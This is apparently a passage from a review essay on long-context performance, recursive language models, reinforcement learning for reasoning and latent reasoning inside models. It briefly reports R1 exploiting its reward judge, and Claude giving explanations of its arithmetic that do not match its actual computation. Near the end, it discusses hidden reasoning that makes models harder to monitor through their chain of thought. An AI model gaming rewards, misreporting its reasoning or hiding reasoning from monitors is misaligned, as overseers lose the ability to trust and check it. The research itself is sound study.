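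Models have improved quickly at finding things in long texts. In MRCR, a widely used test, a model must reproduce a particular passage from a long text that contains several similar ones. In the version with eight such passages, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks*, a March 2026 comparison. At one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. In September, the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 96.3% for that model and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens.

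Older research found that models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text. Google's *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* finds no such effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, even close to the model's context limit. But *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 used evidence least when it was in the middle, in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

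Finding a passage is also easier than keeping track of everything in a text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on recall, state tracking and pattern learning. In recall tasks, the answer is somewhere in the text. State tracking includes tasks such as following balls under cups as someone swaps the cups, and pattern learning includes tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games.

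At 512,000 tokens, these leading models were close to perfect on recall. On three of the state-tracking tasks, which involved cups, piles of coins and orders in a market, they often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing, and sometimes did worse. Among other models, scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Pattern-learning scores sometimes rose at first but then fell, even though longer inputs contain more examples and should have made the task easier.

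A lack of memory doesn't explain the failures on the cups task. Tracking the balls' positions takes the same small amount of memory however many swaps there are, and a short program could solve the task perfectly. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, because many real tasks are too loosely structured for it. They also allowed the reasoning models only 16,000 extra tokens in the main tests. If describing a swap takes about 15 tokens, an input of 128,000 tokens contains more than 8,000 swaps, which leaves about two tokens of reasoning for each. One Qwen model worked through the swaps one by one and ran out of tokens at swap 817.

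The test therefore partly measures what models can do without writing out every step, which a fixed number of layers makes difficult. But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because raising it from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought little further improvement. Some models also made mistakes early. In a market-forecasting task, GPT-OSS-120B inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in a list, and ignored the other evidence.

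Tests of simple tasks that require thoroughness show similar declines. *Staying on Task* (2026) gave models tasks such as sorting long lists of identifiers and looking up variables. On average, accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 62.8% lower than at 4,000. The best model, from DeepSeek, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%. In the sorting task, models often produced a correctly ordered list that contained the wrong items. They could evidently sort, but had copied the items incorrectly.

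How well a model handles a long input depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the input's length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps the input at 128,000 tokens in most of its tests while making the questions harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did quite well on some of the easier versions, but their performance fell sharply as the difficulty rose.

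*LEAPS* doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, and models have improved so quickly at retrieval that these scores may soon be out of date. For now, though, the size of a model's window is a poor guide to how much text it can reason about carefully.

### Summaries and memory files

A system can also avoid filling the window. *You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes a long-input task, which comes with a lot of information, from a long context, in which the model has a lot of text in front of it at one step. A long-input task doesn't require a long context if the software shows the model a little of the input at a time. If nothing manages the context, the record of a long job accumulates until it fills the window.

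Summarizing, which developers call compaction, is the most common remedy. It suits work in which old details stop mattering, but it is hard to predict which ones will. OpenAI gives the example of a long debugging session in which the summary leaves out why an earlier fix failed. The model may then waste time trying that fix again. Each new summary also compresses the last one, so losses can add up.

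In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. This puts it in Cui and colleagues' third class, since the original text still exists and the model can retrieve it. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much it helps.

The rules for handling context can make a large difference to a model's score. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, compares two runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. It scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the test's standard software and 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own, so the first score alone badly understated what the model could do. OpenAI's software preserved the model's internal reasoning between requests, so that it could build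 on earlier work, and summarized long sessions. Because both changed at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

Memory files let the model decide what to keep. Anthropic tested them with *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which the player builds a deck over a long series of fights. Files that persisted between sessions improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Anthropic doesn't report the scores, so the size of either improvement is unclear. Still, the result bears on Newman's doubt about whether models could learn what to store and when. Both models had the same kind of memory, but the newer one benefited much more from it, so it evidently had more of this skill.

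### Models that call themselves

A file is of limited use if the model has to load all of it into its window to work on it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by storing the text as a variable in a Python session and giving the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up and search it. The code can also call a language model on any piece and save the reply in another variable.

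Suppose you want to know how many of 50,000 customer letters are complaints. The model can write a loop that sends each letter to a fresh copy of the model, has it classify the letter as a complaint or not, and counts the complaints. Each copy receives only one letter. The main model's context contains the code, a shortened version of whatever the code prints, and the total. The loop makes the 50,000 requests, so the main model doesn't have to write them out. The final answer can also be longer than the window, since the program can assemble it from stored pieces.

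Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which has a window of 272,000 tokens, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the extra calls. The scores below are out of 100.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Classifying and counting entries (131,000) | Finding pairs of entries (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
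| Summarizing when the window fills | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored text, no calls to other copies | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Stored text, calls one level deep | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Stored text, calls up to three levels deep | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the 1,000 documents because they didn't fit in its window. In the last column, it got almost nothing right even though the text takes up only about an eighth of the window. That task requires comparing nearly every entry with every other, and a list of 1,000 entries has almost 500,000 pairs. The model couldn't do that much work in one go, and summarizing the text doesn't help.

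Calling other copies of the model adds little when the task is to find a few facts in a large collection. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on the 1,000 documents when it could read them from a file, slightly more than any of the recursive systems. The comparison with summarizing is also a little unfair, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries, to save money. Recursion helps most clearly on tasks where almost every line matters, such as the pairs task, where OpenCode with a file scored only 4.8.

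Recursion also changes what "append-only" means in practice. In *Recursive Language Models*, the model makes recursive calls through code, but *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a version in which the model writes special markers to open a subproblem and return an answer. The model sees only the active context at any time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the same process as solving the subproblem in a separate local context and returning only the answer to the context above.

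A model exploring a maze could open a subproblem for each of ten corridors and get back "dead end" from nine of them. Its main context would then contain nine short replies instead of nine failed explorations, so those failures would be less likely to mislead it. But if a reply is wrong, the main context doesn't have the reasoning that might reveal the mistake.

The copies can also work in parallel. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes software that lets a model explore several alternatives at the same time by sending a batch of requests to other copies. Commercial systems already do something similar on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the model can coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, during engineering work that lasts days.

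In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the typical recursive run cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but the average run cost more because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. Deeper recursion also hurt a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, on some tasks. Its score on classifying and counting fell from 48.0 with calls one level deep to 26.0 with two levels. It often made errors in its code, and the copies it called made the same kinds of errors.

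A model also has to divide the problem sensibly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another. The recursive system raised the model's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, with very large gains in chess and logic. But scores fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the prompt explained how to break the problems down, the system beat the ordinary model in every subject and scored 65.6% overall, though only 32.0% in mathematics.

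Some of this skill can come from training. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively on unrelated tasks. Its scores as a recursive system rose by a median of 28.3%, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes. They also used reinforcement learning to train a four-billion-parameter model on a version of MRCR with inputs of 64,000 tokens and two similar passages. This also improved its performance on inputs of a million tokens with eight similar passages.

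## Whether training on finished text prevents search and backtracking

Newman argued that training on finished text gives a model little help in learning to plan and revise. This could be true because the text contains too few examples of people searching for an answer, or because next-token prediction is a poor way to learn planning even from good examples. Researchers have tested both explanations, mostly with small puzzles in which they control everything the model is trained on.

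### The first step on a star-shaped map

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a planning task that is easy to solve but that ordinary training fails to teach. The task can be pictured as a rail network with one central station and several lines that run out from it and never meet again. The model gets a shuffled list of the links between neighboring stations, followed by the center and the destination, and has to write out the route. If the center is station 7, the lines are 7–3–12 and 7–9–4, and the destination is 4, the answer is 7, 9, 4. The only real choice is between 3 and 9, and the easy way to make it is to trace the line back from the destination.

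During training, the model predicts each token of the correct answer with all the previous correct tokens as input, a procedure called teacher forcing. To predict the 4, it already has "7, 9" as input and only needs to look up the link that starts at 9. This shortcut works for every station after the first choice, without using the destination.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn more only from the first choice. To get that choice right, it has to trace the whole line back internally, and training doesn't reward a partly correct method. If tracing takes five steps and the model could try any of ten operations at each, there are 100,000 combinations, of which perhaps only one works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of steps.

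They trained two transformers and a Mamba model, which is recurrent, on up to 200,000 such maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. The models fit the training data perfectly but did no better on the new maps than picking a line at random, which gives about 50% accuracy with two lines and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first station, the models nearly always followed that station's line to its end, even if the destination was elsewhere.

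The model goes wrong at the first choice because it never learned how to make it. This differs from the problem LeCun describes, in which errors build up as a model writes. Mamba failed too, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

Changing what the model predicts can fix the problem. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the route backwards, from the destination to the center, even models trained from scratch could learn the task, because each station has only one station before it. They also tried hiding the correct answer during training, which makes the shortcut impossible. This worked on some of the easier maps, but on most maps the models couldn't fit even the training data.

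Later researchers found better remedies. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained eight-layer transformers to also predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear. On maps with five lines of five stations, this was the only method compared that reached perfect accuracy. Training models to predict several exact future tokens failed. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state, and the network solved close to 100% of the maps of every shape tested. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) confirmed on maps of several sizes that ordinary next-token training still fails. A small transformer can therefore make the first choice correctly, but next-token prediction on finished routes doesn't teach it to do so.

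Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that the same thing happens with stories. An author may have to plan a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first on the page, while a model can learn to predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory it has already seen.

In this task, the model also has to commit to a route before writing anything. If it could write out one line, notice that the line ends in the wrong place and try another, it would need at most five attempts on a map with five lines, but finished routes contain no examples of this trial and error.

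### Putting the dead ends into the text

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the training text does contain failed attempts. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which the numbers are 2, 3 and 5 and the target is 10. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 must still be used, and combining it with the 10 gives 13 or 7. The search returns to the start and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It returns again, tries 2 + 3 = 5, and reaches 10 by adding the other 5. Written out in order, the search is a single append-only text that includes both dead ends.

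Gandhi and colleagues wrote 12 fairly weak search programs and recorded their searches on 500,000 problems with four numbers each. Only 57% of these searches found a solution. The researchers then trained two models with 250 million parameters from scratch, one on the full searches, including the failures, and the other on a correct, direct solution to each problem.

The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, although it had seen only 285,000 correct solutions, while the model trained on direct solutions solved 25.73%. Both learned by next-token prediction, so next-token prediction can teach backtracking if the training text shows it.

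The search model also improved with practice. In one version, the researchers had it attempt training problems, then trained it on its successful searches. Three rounds of this raised its accuracy by about five percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the recorded search had failed, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 programs could solve. Although 4% is small, it shows that the models weren't confined to the methods they had imitated.

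This experiment involved one game, for which the researchers had programs that could generate as many searches as they liked. Most subjects have no such programs, so developers of general-purpose models need a way for the model to produce useful searches itself.

### Learning from correct answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often shortened to RLVR, provides one. DeepSeek describes its method in Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. For each question, training goes through four steps:

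1. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers, for example by comparing them with a known solution or running code against tests. It also checks that the model has marked off its reasoning from its answer.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the whole group.
4. Training makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more probable and those in worse ones less probable, with limits on how far each update can move the model.

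The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training favors or discourages that answer. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Aᵢ is then about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

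DeepSeek created R1-Zero by applying the method to its pretrained V3 model without first training it on examples of worked reasoning. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. During training, the model's responses grew steadily longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

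R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 in several stages, beginning with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The version trained on these examples scored only 59.0% on AIME. After more reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning, R1 scored 79.8%. Imitating the examples made the model's reasoning easier to read but didn't make it better at mathematics than R1-Zero, which had learned by trial and error.

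DeepSeek used another model to judge qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. It did this only in the last 400 training steps, because R1 learned to exploit the judging model's weaknesses when this training ran longer.

### Why some models improve and others don't

The same training can work very differently on different models. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical reinforcement learning on Countdown to train two models with three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

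The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing: backtracking, verification (checking a result), setting subgoals (breaking a problem into smaller ones), and backward chaining (starting from the target and working out what would lead to it). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama did. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of the habits overall but still rarely backtracked.

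To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the smaller Llama on Countdown solutions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been prompted to use the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. When the fine-tuning examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholder text, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so the extra length didn't explain the improvement.

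Examples that showed the right reasoning habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well as examples with correct answers. Llama evidently needed examples of how a search proceeds, and reinforcement learning could then teach it which searches succeed.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested Newman's premise about training text. They examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent even there. They then selected documents that showed the habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After this training, Llama matched Qwen when both underwent reinforcement learning. A control version, trained on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits, improved little.

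Newman was therefore right that most text hides the process, but the shortage of text that shows it is easy to correct. The pretraining text for DeepSeek's larger V4 model was about four million times as long as the text Llama needed here. But Countdown is a narrow test, and other kinds of work may need other habits.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reinforce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the training therefore only makes existing abilities more reliable. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

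Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

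Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and for most problems found at least one valid solution. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Their claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models has weaker support. It rests partly on measurements of the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, which covered only two problems.

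Distillation, in which a model imitates the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. Learning from text can thus extend what a model can solve, provided the text contains the reasoning.

If Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning deserves less credit for models' reasoning than it gets. But their result is even stronger evidence against the claim that models can't learn to search from text, because it implies that the base models could already search, though unreliably. Among 2,048 attempts at the hardest AIME problems, they found correct base-model solutions that were long and included self-correction. However, Alibaba hasn't published the text it used to train the Qwen models, and some of it may have been worked reasoning from other models.

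Replies in 2026 dispute that a falling pass@k means the model gained no new ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including on a benchmark the model hadn't trained on, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems. The number of problems it can solve can therefore fall even as it learns to solve new ones. Still, 256 failures don't show that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

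Changes to training can prevent some of the losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects correct answers the base model finds only occasionally, and attributes most of the method's advantage to keeping those problems solvable. The test covered one model family and two mathematics benchmarks. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports higher pass@k in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters after training on problems made by combining existing ones. But it allowed at most 32 attempts, and base models often need more than that to overtake trained models.

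*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) improved results at both one and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This is a practical way past the limit, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can exceed it, because the method also relies on a teacher.

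Some new evidence favors Yue and colleagues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed which answers models gave without reshaping how they internally represent arithmetic errors. The dispute isn't over, but the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Standard training mainly makes models succeed more often where they rarely did before. It can also add some solutions and lose others, and better methods reduce the losses.

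Training can make a model much more useful by making its rare successes common. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Both versions would score the same on pass@k with a large enough k, but only the second is of much use. Yue and colleagues themselves note that, with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

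### Whether written reasoning branches, and what it costs

The Countdown searches branch each time they return to an earlier point. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looks for such branches in ordinary reasoning. It labels the steps of a model's text by function, such as inferring, breaking a goal into parts or verifying a result, and treats backtracking as a return to an earlier line of reasoning.

Counting words like "wait" is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. Late in its training on Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A count of such comments would have missed most of the alternatives it explored.

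A model can also explore alternatives by making several independent attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared this approach with backtracking, using the same amount of computing for each. One set of models learned from full searches and backtracked within a single long text. The other learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, succeeding if any of them was right. All were small models trained from scratch.

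| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Better approach with equal computing | Independent attempts | Backtracking |
| Problems solved by the program that wrote the training searches | 57% | About 98% |
| Effect of a larger model on backtracking | No improvement | Clear improvement |

The Stream of Search model's lead over the model trained on direct solutions may have come partly from writing more per problem. In Qin and colleagues' version of Countdown, a model trained on direct solutions did better once it could use the same amount of computing for extra attempts.

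The model that backtracked had copied the weaknesses of the searches it was trained on, and enlarging it from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. This limit persists regardless of scale, but it comes from the training text, not the architecture. Sudoku requires longer chains of decisions, which favors backtracking, and its training searches were good enough that larger models could still learn from them.

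The models also learned to write too much. When Qin and colleagues left the last step out of each training search, the backtracking model did about as well on Countdown as the one making independent attempts. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) found a related tendency in shortest-path problems, where transformers learned inefficient written reasoning more readily than efficient reasoning.

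After reinforcement learning, the Countdown model was no longer limited by the poor examples it had learned from. It solved nearly 70% of new problems, compared with 57% for the program it had imitated, even though the reinforcement learning used only problems from its earlier training. The model trained on direct solutions also improved, to just over 40% on a single attempt. But its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped much less, the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues describe. The effect of reinforcement learning may therefore depend on whether the model has already learned to search.

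Backtracking in a single text takes more computation than making independent attempts of the same total length. Each new token attends to all the earlier ones, including those in abandoned branches, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. A text of 4,000 tokens involves about eight million pairs of tokens, while four separate texts of 1,000 tokens involve about two million in total. But in a separate attempt, the model can't learn from the failures of the others and may repeat them.

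Abandoned branches also take up space in the context window. Gandhi and colleagues limited their 2024 experiment to four numbers partly because a search with five can run to 60,000 tokens, nearly 15 times their model's context window. A window of a million tokens can hold about 16 such searches, but each number added to the game multiplies the possible branches.

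## How much reasoning happens inside the model before it writes

A chain of thought contains only the reasoning that a model writes down. The Qwen model that learned to play Countdown, for example, eventually stopped writing that a result was too high or too low. It still moved on whenever a result missed the target, so it must have made the comparison inside the network. Researchers call this latent reasoning because it takes place in the network's internal numbers rather than in written tokens.

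If a model can plan ahead or follow several routes at once before it writes, its reasoning is less linear than its text. At least one of the supposed limits also changes with scale if newer models can do more of this than older ones.

### Tracing the steps inside a forward pass

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks, built from 30 million units called features. A feature is inactive most of the time and often responds to one recognizable concept, such as Texas.

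For each prompt, the method has five steps:

1. The researchers run the prompt and record which features become active at each token. They copy the attention weights from the original model.
2. They label the features by looking at other texts that activate them.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others, and draw the result as a graph leading from the prompt to the next token.
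4. They remove the parts of the graph that make little difference and group features with similar meanings.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential, because the graph describes the replacement and not Claude itself.

Claude correctly answered "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". It had therefore taken two dependent steps in one pass, without writing the first one down. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a memorized shortcut was operating too.

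### A rhyme chosen early and a sum done two ways

Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. They had expected it to make up the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The intervention worked only at the line break. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the second line became "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme.

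Claude represented two possible endings at once, which is a small amount of branching within a pass. It also chose earlier words to suit the ending, which the small models trained on star-shaped maps never learned to do. Rhyming is easier, though, because the model only has to find a suitable word rather than trace a route. Claude didn't start each word from scratch. Later passes used the plan, which they could get only by attending to the keys and values stored at the line break.

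Claude used a less familiar method to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the memorized fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is more linear than the computation it had used. In another case, Claude already had a target answer and worked backward from it to invent an intermediate result that would lead there, although its written steps ran forward to the answer.

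The researchers also tested the last-digit path when Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal. To predict the year, Claude had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. The same "6 plus 9" feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature controls the last digit.

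These results show that planning and parallel routes occur, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples where it had worked. Even in those, they could explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in about half the poems. In the rest, either the method failed to detect a plan or Claude didn't make one.

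### Extra tokens without content

A model that can compute several things at once might do more if it had more positions to compute in, even if the extra tokens meant nothing. For example, if a row of dots separates the question from the answer, each dot adds a column to the grid of positions and layers. The network can work on a different part of the problem in each column, and the last position can collect the results.

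The dots add parallel computation, but they can't lengthen the longest chain of serial steps. Unlike a written intermediate result, a dot is the same token whatever the network computed, so it carries no result back to the bottom layer. The model therefore stays within TC0.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers can learn to use such filler tokens. One task was a version of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 trios, and the network can check them in parallel because no check depends on another. With filler tokens, the models solved problems they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. But the skill was hard to teach. The models learned it from examples whose written steps could run in parallel, but not from examples in which each step depended on the one before.

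Large commercial models of that period got no clear benefit from filler, but some later ones do. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research had models answer fairly easy competition math problems without writing out any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when Greenblatt added a string of counting numbers after each problem. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much.

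Repetition probably helps because the model processes each word using only the text up to that point. The first time it reads a problem, it processes the opening words without any information about the question that comes later. When the problem is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy to process every word of the second.

The gain from filler may also come from the prompt's wording, since models are sensitive to how a request is phrased. Greenblatt told the model that the numbers would give it extra space to process the problem. Describing the same numbers as a distraction would help separate the two effects. Either way, six percentage points is a small gain compared with what written steps can produce.

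### How hard a problem can a model solve without writing?

Greenblatt also expressed difficulty as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs to solve a problem that the model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes on mathematics problems when it answered without written reasoning.

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They tested the models on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, tool use and other areas, with prompts and output-format restrictions to keep the models from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019.

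Their second measure uses tokens instead of minutes. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, attempted each question eight times, and the researchers recorded the length of the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. When that length was about 1,500 tokens, GPT-5.5 had roughly an even chance of answering the question without writing any reasoning.

The doubling time is uncertain. The best estimate is 373 days, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the human times for many questions, although the trend was roughly the same for questions with measured times alone. Some benchmarks also test factual recall, so memory accounts for part of the result. But models trained to reason in writing may perform below their ability when a prompt forces them to answer at once.

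Neither scale measures serial depth. A person adding up 128 numbers performs 127 additions in a row, which can take several minutes. A network that combines them in pairs, as with the moves in the reordering problem, needs only seven rounds. Similarly, o3-mini may write 1,500 tokens one after another even if many of its steps don't depend on each other. A problem that takes a person a long time can therefore still fit into a fixed number of layers.

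Conversely, tasks that are easy for people can be hard for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. One reader of the study pointed out that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, can't reliably count down while replacing multiples of seven with another word, even with numbers below 100.

Ward and colleagues compare their trend with one from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR found that the time horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks where models could reason in writing. Over four years, that rate would multiply the horizon by about 260, compared with about 15 at the rate without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the two trends separated after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues conclude that most progress since then has come from written reasoning.

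A more recent result suggests that progress in reasoning without writing has sped up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported its results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models in the tests could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes.

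If the horizon doubled once a year, it would take nearly three years to go from six minutes to 40. Ward and colleagues' trend doesn't reach 25 minutes until 2030. The two studies used different problems and compared models with different groups of people, so the 40-minute result isn't directly comparable with that trend. Still, the horizon grew almost sevenfold within one series of tests, which is too large an increase to dismiss as a difference in method.

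### Why newer models can do more in one pass

Improvements in pretraining appear to be an important cause. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that base models, which have been through pretraining only, reasoned better without a chain of thought as they got better at predicting text. Some changes to the architecture also improved this unwritten reasoning. They linked reinforcement learning instead to an increase in models' ability to control what their written reasoning contains.

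Their measure of prediction is perplexity, which researchers often report as a logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do the same for every token in a test text and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

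Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 to the sum and one of 90% contributes 0.11, so a lower score is better.

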